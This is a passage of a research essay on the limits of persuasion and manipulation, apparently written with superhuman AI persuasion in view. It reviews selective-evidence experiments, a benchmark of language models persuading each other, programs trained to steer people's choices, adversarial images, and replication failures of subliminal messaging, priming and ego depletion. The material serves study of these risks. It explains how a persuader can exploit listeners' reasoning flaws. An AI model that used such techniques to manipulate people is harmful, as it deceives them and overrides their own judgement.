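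She has made no mistake. If she is right about how often friends turn out to be salesmen, her beliefs will still average 20% over many such conversations. But a salesman who makes her think salesmen are rarer than they are can move her as far as he likes in one direction. The averaging result limits only persuaders whose behaviour the listener understands, and deceptive persuaders mislead her about theirs.

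### Too much to work out

Grossman also mentions a doctor who really has made important contributions to the study of ulcers. Explaining them to a patient might take four years of medical training, so she can't use information that would help her choose. Evidence therefore can't persuade her as far as it could persuade another doctor.

A listener who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, so only new facts can change her mind. No real person has done this, so real people also learn from arguments. A chess player who is told about a winning move learns something important, even though she could already see the whole board. A persuader can therefore change people's minds by pointing out consequences of facts they already accept, and can choose which consequences to point out.

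For an ordinary listener, selective argument has the same problem as selective evidence. The argument-finding system that Wei Dai imagined would be like the manufacturer with twenty trials. A listener should ask how easily the system could have found an equally good argument if the conclusion were false. She usually has no way to know, and the answer may be different for questions in arithmetic and in politics.

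### What people do about missing evidence

Experiments suggest that people are skeptical when evidence is withheld, but not skeptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a game with a secret number between 1 and 5. One player saw the number and either revealed it or stayed silent, and the other then guessed it. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. If both reasoned perfectly, the first player would reveal every number above 1, and the guesser would guess 1 whenever the first player stayed silent.

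About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 kept quiet, which was the right decision because guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Many people who skilfully hid their own low numbers failed to suspect others of doing the same when they were guessing. Players reached full disclosure by the end of 45 rounds only when everyone learned the true number and the guess after each round. General statistics about how often players hid each number did not produce this result. Someone who buys a house every fifteen years gets very little of the round-by-round feedback that seemed to work.

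Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested something closer to the supplement example. They assigned 414 students to be senders or receivers. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. As made up 45% of the balls in red urns and 10% in yellow urns. The sender then showed the receiver one ball, or up to three in some sessions, and the receiver guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when receivers leaned towards red.

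When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives if senders always show their As. When the sender had drawn fifty balls and could choose which one to show, an A was almost no evidence for a red urn, since a yellow urn would produce at least one A 99.5% of the time. Receivers still put the chance of red at 64%.

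Part of this extra trust was reasonable. A minority of senders (17% of those who had fifty balls and could show three) showed their best balls when the urn was red and held them back when it was yellow, although this lost them money. Their restraint made an A stronger evidence that the urn was red. Farina and colleagues accounted for this by calculating the best response to what senders actually did, and found that receivers made about two-thirds of the correction they needed. For messages of equal quality, receivers lowered their guesses by 17 points instead of 26 when the sender could choose one ball from fifty, and by 28 instead of 43 when the sender could choose three.

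These receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, but people reading an advertisement or a newspaper generally don't know how much evidence the writer had. Leaving out a whole topic may also attract too little suspicion. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could reveal two separate facts instead of one. Senders expected that revealing only one would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but it did not.

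AI systems as listeners raise similar doubts. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) based a test on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, with language models as both persuader and listener. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, argued for 475 claims on subjects people debate online. The main listener moved towards the claims by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale after one message, and 1.27 points over three rounds. Another listener, Mistral-7B, moved 1.48 points after a single message from the same persuader.

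The listeners reported a position on a scale, so even a perfect reasoner could move somewhat, as the judge's extra convictions show. But a sixfold difference between two listeners who heard the same persuader on the same claims suggests that the result depended more on the listener than on the strength of the evidence. Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts, and these reviewers judged the main listener's changes of mind mostly sensible, but the check did not cover Mistral-7B.

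### A limit set by evidence can be high

Evidence can still be a strong way to persuade people. Suppose the supplement works, and the manufacturer runs ten trials and publishes all of them. He would typically get nine positives and one negative. The patient's odds would rise from 0.25 to about 700, making her 99.9% sure that it works. Even a sceptic who began at 1% would end up at about 97%. Neither of them would have made an error, and the manufacturer would have used no trick.

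If the supplement did not work, the same ten trials would typically produce three positives, and publishing all ten would leave her almost certain that it was useless. How far evidence can move her toward a claim depends on whether the claim is true and how much good evidence there is for it. A persuader who can choose the subject can move her much further than one who has to defend a particular false claim, because it can look for claims that are both true and useful to it. An AI that knew far more than its listeners, and could prove it, might move them a long way with evidence alone.

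Evidence can move listeners who reason well a long way only if they start out wrong or unsure. Once a patient is 99.9% sure of a conclusion, nobody can make her much more confident in it. Showing her the same trial again should have no effect, because she already knows the result.

More evidence also helps only if it is independent. The calculation for ten trials assumes that an error in one trial doesn't make the same error more likely in the others. If all ten used the same faulty blood pressure monitor, they would probably share its error, and she would learn little more from ten positive results than from one.

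## Whether exploiting mental flaws has a limit in principle

The averaging result does not apply to manipulation, because the listener either reasons badly or misjudges how the persuader chooses what to say. Any limit on manipulation has to come from something else, such as how human minds work or how much a persuader can find out about them.

Exploiting mental flaws must have a limit in a narrow sense. A message of 1,000 characters that uses only the 26 letters and the space can take about 10^1431 forms, so one of those messages would move a particular patient at least as far as any other. But nobody knows how far that is, and there are too many messages to try them all. A persuader would need either a theory of how people go wrong or a model of the listener on which to test messages quickly. Psychological theories have a mixed record, since several famous findings about priming and willpower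 did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Inconsistency is one flaw we can identify without psychology. Suppose the patient prefers drug A to drug B because it has fewer side effects, B to C because it is cheaper, and C to A because she needs to take it only once a week. Each preference makes sense, but together they form a circle. If she has drug A, she will pay £1 to swap it for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. She is now £3 poorer and has the drug she started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. As long as her preferences stay the same, the seller can repeat it without lying until she runs out of money.

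Most people would notice the circle long before they lost everything. The buyer could break it by deciding that side effects matter most. The seller might do better by spreading the swaps over several years or describing the drugs differently each time. In principle the seller could take everything she owns, but in practice the limit depends on how soon she notices. The seller gets her money without changing what she believes about the drugs.

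People can drop exploitable habits when they see the results. In rock, paper, scissors, they often repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost, which makes them predictable. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) found that people played almost randomly against computer opponents with no weakness to exploit. When beating an opponent sometimes required going against the usual habit, they learned to do so. But these players saw the result of each move immediately, unlike the victim of a slow money pump.

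### Programs trained to steer choices

A persuader doesn't need to know which flaws people have if a computer program can find them by trial and error. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to do this in three simple games. Training directly on people would have taken too long because it requires a huge number of attempts, so they first recorded how people normally played each game and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained another program, the adversary, against this simulated player, and rewarded it when the player did what the experimenters wanted. They tested the adversary on real people, recruited online, only after its training was finished.

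In one game, players chose between two squares 100 times, and each time saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal was to make people choose one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would pay, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so neither was better overall. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had favoured neither square.

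In simulations, the adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, the adversary placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player would miss them. Some simulated players would try the other square, find nothing, and return to the target in the next round. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square in the round when they returned to the target.

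The human players may not have made a mistake. They had seen one square give rewards more often than the other, so it was sensible to prefer it. The adversary misled them by controlling which results they saw, much as the supplement manufacturer did by advertising only his good trials. They had no reason to suspect that anyone was hiding rewards.

The go/no-go game is a better test of a mental weakness. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary could change only the timing of the rare symbols, and it had no information about the current player's performance. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the rare symbols at random times. They still got about 97% of the rounds right. The adversary placed more of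 the rare symbols late in the game, when people tended to make more errors, but it still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people alert again.

The third game tested trust over ten rounds. In each round the player received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to repay. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a program that repaid random amounts. Another adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, ended with a smaller gap between its earnings and those of its 155 players than the random program did.

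In this game the training produced a trick that human swindlers have long used, which is to win people's trust before taking their money. In the game with two squares, human designers did about as well as the training. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to test whether psychological principles or quantitative models of choice were better at steering people in that game. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry written by hand, on the theory that people like regular patterns. Rewards on the target came at regular, slowly lengthening intervals. If a player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until the player went back to the target.

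Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with the trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that this beat every other entry and take it as support for psychological principles. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes instead that quantitative models worked best, perhaps because it compares a different set of entries. Two very different methods both reached about 70%, which might hint at a ceiling for this game, but two methods are too few to establish one. Any such ceiling would not come from the rules, which allow a player to choose the target every time.

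The stakes were also tiny. Among people who played against the hand-written algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents on average and the rest earned 24.6. Nobody had an opinion about the squares beforehand, a good reason to think hard about them, or a friend to ask. Steering people seems much harder outside such games. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm had an effect size (d) of 1.16, while a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) of nudges that they cite estimated an average of 0.04 after allowing for unpublished failed studies.

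### Images altered to change what people see

Slight changes to many pixels, in a pattern computed for the purpose, can make an image-recognition program label a photograph of an elephant as a clock, although people see only a little noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such patterns also affect people. In one experiment, 389 people looked for as long as they liked at two altered versions of the same photograph and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. One version had a pattern computed to make programs label the photograph a cat, and the other had a pattern for a different object, such as a truck.

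With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, people chose the version that the pattern predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 85.3% for a neural network. The human effect was small but too consistent to be due to chance, and it grew with larger changes. The patterns could sway a close choice, but people made few mistakes when asked what an altered photograph showed, even with changes of 16 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues did not test whether a pattern could make a politician's face look more trustworthy.

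An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), reported that people's agreement with image-recognition programs on adversarial images was weak and fell almost to chance in better-controlled experiments. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. That explanation fits the 2023 experiment less well, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question.

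Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects from a better model of human vision. They computed their patterns with neural networks trained to resist small changes to images, which makes the networks respond more like the primate visual system. They also allowed bigger changes, up to about a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. Their 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the pattern aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

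These people may not have been wrong either. If a picture of a dog gains enough of a cat's features, "cat" is a reasonable answer after a fifth of a second. The contrast between the networks is more informative, because it shows how much an adversary's success depends on an accurate model of the target. Similarly, Dezfouli and colleagues found that an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got their simulated human player to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Researchers have good models of vision, and *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses one to compute images that should push activity in a high-level visual area of the brain towards a chosen pattern. Nobody has a comparably good model of how people form political or medical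 beliefs.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a mathematical argument by Ford and colleagues that any person or program that sometimes mislabels noisy images must be vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes. The images in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment consisted of 150,528 numbers each. Suppose we add a random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation *s*. By Pythagoras' theorem, this noise moves the image a distance of about *s* × √150,528, or 388*s*. If a viewer mislabels 1% of the noisy images, a theorem about bell-curve noise implies that at least half of them lie within 2.33*s* of an image the viewer would mislabel. So for at least half of the noisy images, a well-chosen further change less than a hundredth as large as the noise could cause a mistake.

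The argument doesn't show how to find the mistakes, and it doesn't carry over directly to conversation, because the distance between two sentences has no obvious meaning. But it suggests that we cannot infer how well people would cope with carefully chosen messages from how well they cope with ordinary ones.

### Narrow channels and slow feedback

A persuader who can send only two different messages can produce at most two different reactions, so a channel can in principle carry too little information to exploit mental flaws. Text carries enough in practice, since ten yes-or-no signals can pick out one of 1,024 outcomes and a typed sentence can carry far more information than that. But the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' games controlled which rewards or symbols the players saw, and a persuader limited to text doesn't have that kind of control over the listener's surroundings.

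Slow feedback is probably the bigger obstacle. The adversary for the two squares needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, which were possible only because it practised on a simulated player. The simulated player had learned from the records of just 484 people, and its predictions may be poor when an adversary drives it into situations the records do not cover. The real players did follow the target less often than the simulated one, although Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be because the real players were different people from those who supplied the records.

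With important beliefs, a persuader may have to wait a long time to learn whether it succeeded. If its goal is for the patient to still be taking the drug in a year, each round of learning takes a year. Talking to thousands of patients at once gives more data in each round but doesn't shorten the rounds. A persuader could train on what people say right after a conversation, as Barnes imagined, but it might then become very good at producing agreement that fades by the following week.

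### Listeners who push back

People also learn about persuasion from experience. Someone who has bought a few used cars knows that "another buyer is coming this afternoon" is often untrue. Marketing researchers call this persuasion knowledge, which includes knowing which tactics persuaders use, what they want, and how to respond. People can also get some of it from a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that AI systems can present information selectively and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. One version also included which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. The intervention gave some protection.

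Such a warning should help against selective argument, because it tells listeners something about the selection. It may not help enough, since the receivers in the urn experiment knew how many balls the sender had drawn and still discounted the evidence too little. Knowing about a tactic doesn't always defeat it either, and a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. A listener could also always refuse to change her mind because of an argument she cannot assess, but she would then reject some good arguments.

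Another defence is reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away a freedom to choose. A teenager may become keener on a friend after his parents forbid him to see her. Reactance can make obvious pressure backfire, but a persuader who can predict it can use it, for instance by arguing for the opposite of what he wants. It also doesn't protect people from influence they don't notice. The players choosing between squares had no reason to resist, because as far as they knew they were choosing freely.

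### How well people guard against lies

Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), argues that people have evolved to be good at deciding whom and what to believe. Believing everything benefits listeners only if speakers share their interests, which is true of the cells of one body but rarely of people. An earlier review, Mercier (2017), describes how people check a message by comparing it with what they already believe, considering whether the speaker is competent and means well, and evaluating the arguments. On this view, people reject useful messages more often than they accept harmful ones, and cases such as false confessions and quack medicine are failures of a system that mostly works.

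The theory fits the poor record of mass propaganda, but each check relies on cues that a persuader can fake. Mercier once gave €20 to a stranger who said he was a doctor who had lost his wallet. He also describes Samuel Thompson, a swindler in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson greeted strangers as old acquaintances, complained that people no longer trusted each other, and bet that they would not trust him with their watches. Some handed them over, partly because refusing a man of their own social class would have caused a scene.

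*Book Review*, on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are not generally gullible but argues that Mercier underestimates deception. People who reject whatever conflicts with their views will readily accept lies that fit those views. Humans also evolved among people they met face to face, so the failures of mass campaigns are weak evidence of how well one person can deceive another. And vigilant audiences may force deceivers to perform more convincingly, as the anthropologist Manvir Singh proposed to explain the elaborate performances of shamans, who compete to seem powerful.

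A defender of Mercier could reply that €20 and a watch are small losses, and that nobody counted the people who walked away. But his evolutionary argument is strongest for the kinds of deception our ancestors often met. Mercier acknowledged in 2017 that people might be gullible when faced with newer challenges such as clever marketing. An AI could also make some old cues unreliable. A long, thoughtful letter used to show that the writer had spent an hour on it, but a machine can write one in seconds for each of a million people.

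### Obstacles of principle and of practice

Some limits on manipulation would hold against any persuader. No persuader can extract more money than the victim can get hold of, or fully control choices that the victim makes at random. If a payment needs two people's approval and the persuader can reach only one of them, nothing it writes to that person will release the money. These are limits on what people do, and nobody has found a counterpart of the averaging result that limits how far a manipulator can move the beliefs of someone who reasons imperfectly. The arguments from inconsistent preferences and from noisy images suggest that any imperfect reasoner has exploitable weaknesses, but they don't establish how large those weaknesses are.

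Slow feedback, inaccurate models of the listener, vigilance and reactance are practical obstacles, because each depends on what the persuader knows or how the listener happens to respond. Practical obstacles can still be decisive. A long random password is somewhere on a finite list, for example, but no computer could work through the list in time. Minds are easier to attack than passwords in one respect, because a listener who hesitates, asks a question or half agrees shows the persuader which approach is working, while a wrong password gives no hint of how close it was.

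## Hidden messages, priming and willpower after the replications

A persuader without a good model of a listener could still try tricks that seem to work on almost anyone. Advertisers and psychologists described several in the twentieth century, claiming that a message on screen for less than a millisecond could sell drinks, that a few words about old age could make students walk more slowly, and that a few minutes of self-control could use up a person's willpower. If these claims were true, getting around someone's reasoning would take little effort. Other researchers have since repeated these experiments, usually with many more people, and most of the effects have shrunk or disappeared.

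### Messages too quick to see

Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* describes a press conference that market researcher James Vicary called in September 1957. He said he had spent six weeks flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, according to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history for the American advertising agencies' trade association. Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising.

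Vokey's textbook chapter *Subliminal Messages* describes what happened when others checked Vicary's claims. An independent company tested his machine and found no increase in sales of either product. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme and received no extra calls. About 500 viewers wrote in. Almost half of them said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn, and none guessed the real message. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had done no research beyond what he needed for a patent.

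Vicary's flashes lasted about a third of a millisecond, which was probably too short for any effect. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the objective threshold, people guess no better than chance whether anything appeared. The subjective threshold is higher, and just below it people feel that they are guessing but are right more often than chance. Two American researchers found this in themselves in 1884, when they judged tiny differences in pressure on their fingertips. A hidden message could work only between the two thresholds, and Vokey places Vicary's flashes below both.

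He says the same of the messages on subliminal self-help tapes, which buyers played to improve their memory or self-esteem. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues had 237 people who wanted these improvements use a tape for a month. They switched some of the labels, so that some people who thought they had a memory tape had a self-esteem tape. The hidden messages did not have the effects their makers claimed. Participants improved somewhat on both measures, whichever tape they used. The visible label did affect what many of them believed, as more than a third thought they had improved in the area it named.

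Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, combined 23 results from nine articles on whether subliminal messages affect which product people choose. The average effect was a d of 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from -0.06 to 0.07. After he dropped two outliers, the average rose to 0.12, which by his calculation is like raising a success rate from 47% to 53%.

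Even this small effect is doubtful. Both of the results he dropped were strongly negative, so dropping them raised the average. Ten of the 23 results come from one study with 106 people per test, and four from another with 425, so his total of 3,565 participants probably counts many people several times. According to the encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal*, the researcher who reported one of the early positive findings in 1970 failed to repeat it with a colleague in 1989 and retracted the claim.

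Karremans, Stroebe and Claus revived the idea in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006). They flashed the brand name Lipton Ice 25 times while people did a visual task, then asked them to choose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. The flashes made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. This result is much more plausible than Vicary's story, since someone who already wants a drink may need only a slight push towards one brand.

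Later experiments have given mixed support. *Who does Red Bull give wings to* reports an online experiment in which people shown the brand name subliminally said they wanted the drink more than people shown a scrambled version of it (averages of 3.41 and 2.57). The difference was only just significant, and the researchers could not control how long the words stayed on participants' screens. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, who showed 173 students a drink brand for 17 milliseconds. Telling the students beforehand that they would see a subliminal message, and that such messages can affect behaviour, removed the message's effect on thirsty students, which suggests that subliminal messages work only on people who don't know about them.

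*Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, a conference paper by Huestegge, describes a larger attempt. The first experiment, with 230 people, found some hints of an effect. The second found none in 146 people, whom the researchers had made as thirsty as they could. At most, these studies suggest that a hidden brand name sometimes tips a choice between two drinks, and none of them made anyone want something they did not already want.

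### Words that speed up other words

Researchers can reproduce one effect of hidden words. If people see "cat" too briefly to notice it and then see "dog", they recognise "dog" slightly faster. This is called masked priming, because experimenters cover the first word with a pattern straight after showing it. The University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) describes a reliable way that Greenwald's laboratory found to produce the effect. The second word had to follow within a tenth of a second, and people had to respond quickly. Greenwald described unconscious thought as "a pretty dumb but fast processor".

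The effect of a hidden logo may last a little longer when the brand is familiar. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, an unseen McDonald's logo still helped people sort the word "McDonald's" more than five seconds later. But sorting a word faster doesn't show that people want a hamburger, and buying one takes longer than five seconds.

It is also hard to be sure that people did not see the hidden word. Experimenters often test this by asking participants to guess what appeared, and then keep only those who do no better than chance. But someone who half sees the words and guesses right 60% of the time will still get ten or fewer right in about a quarter of 20-question tests with two choices per question. The experimenter will therefore sometimes keep people who saw the words, and some influence that looks unconscious may be conscious.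 *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* (2025) reviews language experiments with this problem in mind, including how reliable their visibility tests are.

### Old age and walking speed

The psychologists John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows made a much bolder claim in *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996). They asked students to unscramble sentences, and gave some of them sentences with words related to old age. Someone then secretly timed the students as they walked down the corridor to leave. Those who had read the old-age words took about a second longer than the others. The words were in plain view, but the students apparently did not suspect that the sentences affected how they walked.

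Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog that re-examines psychological research, reports that Bargh and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time, and found effects of d = 1.04 and 0.79. At 1.04, a random student who had read the old-age words would be slower than a random student who had not about 77% of the time, a very large effect for a handful of words. The 1996 experiments inspired many attempts to change behaviour with reminders of money, God or success.

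In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Belgium repeated the walking experiment with 120 people, timing the walk with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they told some experimenters to expect participants who had read the words to walk slowly and told others to expect them to walk fast. The words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected it. Doyen and colleagues suspected that experimenters' expectations had also produced the original result. Bargh replied that his experimenters had not known which students had read the words.

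If Doyen and colleagues were right, students did respond to a cue without noticing it, but the cue came from a person in the room. That finding would matter more than the original claim to someone studying live persuasion. However, the second experiment had only 50 participants and deserves the same caution as Bargh's.

Doyen's failure was not the first. Researchers in the Netherlands included the same comparison in a 1998 paper and got effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Students they had asked to judge a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, walked faster. The researchers presented this reversal as their main discovery and attributed the weak ordinary effect to their procedure. Replication Index argues that when the basic effect failed to appear, several other papers similarly reported that priming worked only in certain people or conditions.

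Replication Index combined the 15 tests available in 2012 and, after correcting for missing studies, estimated an effect of 0.42, with a confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect is that size, an experiment with 30 people has about a 20% chance of a significant result, so Bargh and colleagues had about a 4% chance of getting two in a row. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had praised priming research in a bestselling book, urged its leaders to settle the matter by retesting the effects in several laboratories. They never ran the tests, although about 400 people would have given them a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40.

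### How missing studies inflate an average

Defenders of priming can point to hundreds of successful experiments, but these may not show that it works, because chance and selective publication can produce many successes for a useless trick. Suppose 1,000 teams each test such a trick on 30 people, 15 in each group. By chance, about 25 teams will find a significant effect in the direction they hoped for. With groups this small, an effect must reach a d of about 0.75 to be significant. If journals publish only those 25 experiments, readers will see 25 successes and no failures, with an average effect of about 0.9.

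This is publication bias, which arises when a study's chance of being published depends on what it found. It can happen without anyone cheating, because editors may find null results dull and researchers may not bother to write them up. Combining the published studies in a meta-analysis doesn't remove the bias, because the average of 25 inflated estimates is still inflated.

Publication bias makes larger published studies report smaller effects than small ones do, because an effect of about 0.2 is enough to be significant with 200 people in each group. Statisticians use this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Other methods assume that null results are less likely to be published by some amount, then calculate the average effect that would have produced the published record.

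Weingarten and colleagues, in *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), combined 133 studies that exposed people to words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect of about 0.35. Dai, White and colleagues, in *Priming Behavior* (2022), combined 359 studies with a wider range of primes and found an average effect of 0.38. They also tried several corrections, and the corrected estimate depended heavily on which one they used.

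| Method | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.38 |
| Assumes journals strongly favour significant results in either direction | 0.28 |
| Trend with study precision, gentler version (PEESE) | 0.20 |
| Assumes journals strongly favour significant results in the predicted direction | 0.06 |
| Trend with study precision, harsher version (PET) | -0.02 |

Dai and colleagues preferred the more favourable corrections and concluded that priming is real. They pointed out that PET performs badly when results vary as much as these do, and that their collection included negative effects, which suggests that journals did publish some results in the "wrong" direction. The Dutch experiment with the Queen Mother supports them on that point, since its main published finding was a reversal. Another method still found a significant effect even when it assumed that successful results were 10,000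 times as likely to be published as unsuccessful ones.

*Priming* (Replication Index, 2026) disagrees, using the slightly different figures in the published version. It treats the preregistered studies, which had an average effect of 0.02, as the most damaging evidence. But Dai and colleagues had collected only three preregistered reports, which they thought were too few to overturn the rest.

The critics have the better case here, because there are other careful tests besides the few preregistered reports. In the first Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues ran the same 13 published experiments on each of 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. Two of the experiments involved priming. In one, people saw a picture of an American flag before answering questions about politics. In the other, they saw a faint image of banknotes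 before saying how fair they thought society was. Both effects were close to zero.

Priming could affect behaviour without bypassing reason. Dai and colleagues report that people could see the primes in about 83% of the studies they collected. They also found that words about an action had less effect when the experimenters had made that action less attractive. A student who reads "succeed" and then tries harder at a puzzle may have remembered that she likes doing well.

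New claims still appear. *In Visceral Control* (2025) reports that people's current bodily needs determine which primes affect them, so that a hungry person who has seen the colour orange chooses differently among foods but not among other products. This resembles the finding about thirst and iced tea. The new claim may be right, but priming researchers have often found effects limited to special conditions, and Huestegge's second experiment shows that such an effect can easily vanish when someone deliberately creates those conditions.

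### Running out of willpower

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. If the theory is right, a manipulator could tire people out with small demands before making a large one.

Roy Baumeister and colleagues tested the theory in *Ego Depletion* (1998) with 67 hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, while others had to leave them alone and eat radishes. The students then tried to solve puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who had eaten biscuits after about 19. Students who had been offered no food lasted about 21 minutes, which suggests that resisting the biscuits made students give up sooner, rather than that eating them helped students persist.

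Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the theory in a 2010 meta-analysis, *Ego Depletion and the Strength Model of Self-Control*, and found an average effect size of 0.62. The theory seemed unusually well supported, but the published tests were mostly small and had the same problem as the priming studies.

Hagger then helped organise a much stricter test. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), 23 laboratories ran the same procedure on 2,141 people. One group did a tedious task in which they had to hold back a response to certain words, and the other did an easier version. Both groups then did a second task that required self-control. The effect size was 0.04, with a confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the first task was a poor test of self-control, because participants had not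 first formed a habit to resist.

Vohs led the next large test herself. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which chose one of two procedures. The planned analysis found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a modest one. A later, unplanned analysis suggested a larger effect among people who said they were more tired, but that pattern needs its own test.

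*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), by Junhua Dang and colleagues, found slightly more support for the effect. In 12 laboratories, 1,775 people first named the ink colours of words, some of which spelled out a different colour, and then had to look away from a flash on the screen. The first task made people worse at the second by a d of 0.10, or 0.16 after the researchers removed people who may have been responding at random.

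An effect of 0.10 means that a random tired person does worse than a random rested one about 53% of the time. Detecting it reliably takes roughly 1,570 people in each group, which is about fifty times as many in total as the radish experiment had. If a few minutes of self-control does weaken people, the effect is too small for the 1998 experiment to have had much chance of detecting it.

### A fixed trick and a persuader who adapts

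Psychologists had good reasons to want these effects to be real, and decades to look for reliable versions of them. The failed replications therefore count against any argument for superhuman persuasion that depends on an easy, general way to get people to accept an idea without scrutinizing it. They do not show that people reason well. Many other effects in the Many Labs project held up, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and a version of the framing effect, in which people choose differently between identical options depending on the wording. A persuader can use these effects successfully, at least on questions where the listener has little information.

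Replication projects also test something narrower than persuasion, because they check whether a published effect is real by giving everyone the same words, in the same order, for the same length of time. A con artist drops a line that isn't working, and the programs that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer people's choices adjusted each move according to the last one. A null result for one script is therefore weak evidence about someone who can try a second script after seeing how the first went.

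An average can also hide opposite reactions. If old-age words slowed half of the students and sped up the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, but a persuader who learned which students were which could use the words on both groups. Some researchers have claimed patterns of this kind. One 2002 paper, for example, found priming only in people who scored high on self-consciousness. Those claims also rest on small studies. If reactions differed that much, walking speeds would vary more among students who had read the words than among those who had not, and anyone could check this in the existing data.

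Even tiny effects could matter to someone who reaches enough people. A d of 0.10 would shift an evenly split decision to 54 to 46, which would change 40,000 decisions in a campaign with a million contacts. But the persuader would first have to get all of those people to do a tedious colour-naming task, and then to decide soon afterwards.

A more basic limitation of the depletion studies is that they tested only mild tiredness. The volunteers did demanding tasks for minutes, knew the session would soon end and could leave. The patient who had not slept for two nights was in a different condition, and so are suspects whom police question through the night. A null result after a few minutes of effort does not show how easily people in those conditions would give in.

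## How much fear and other emotional appeals change people

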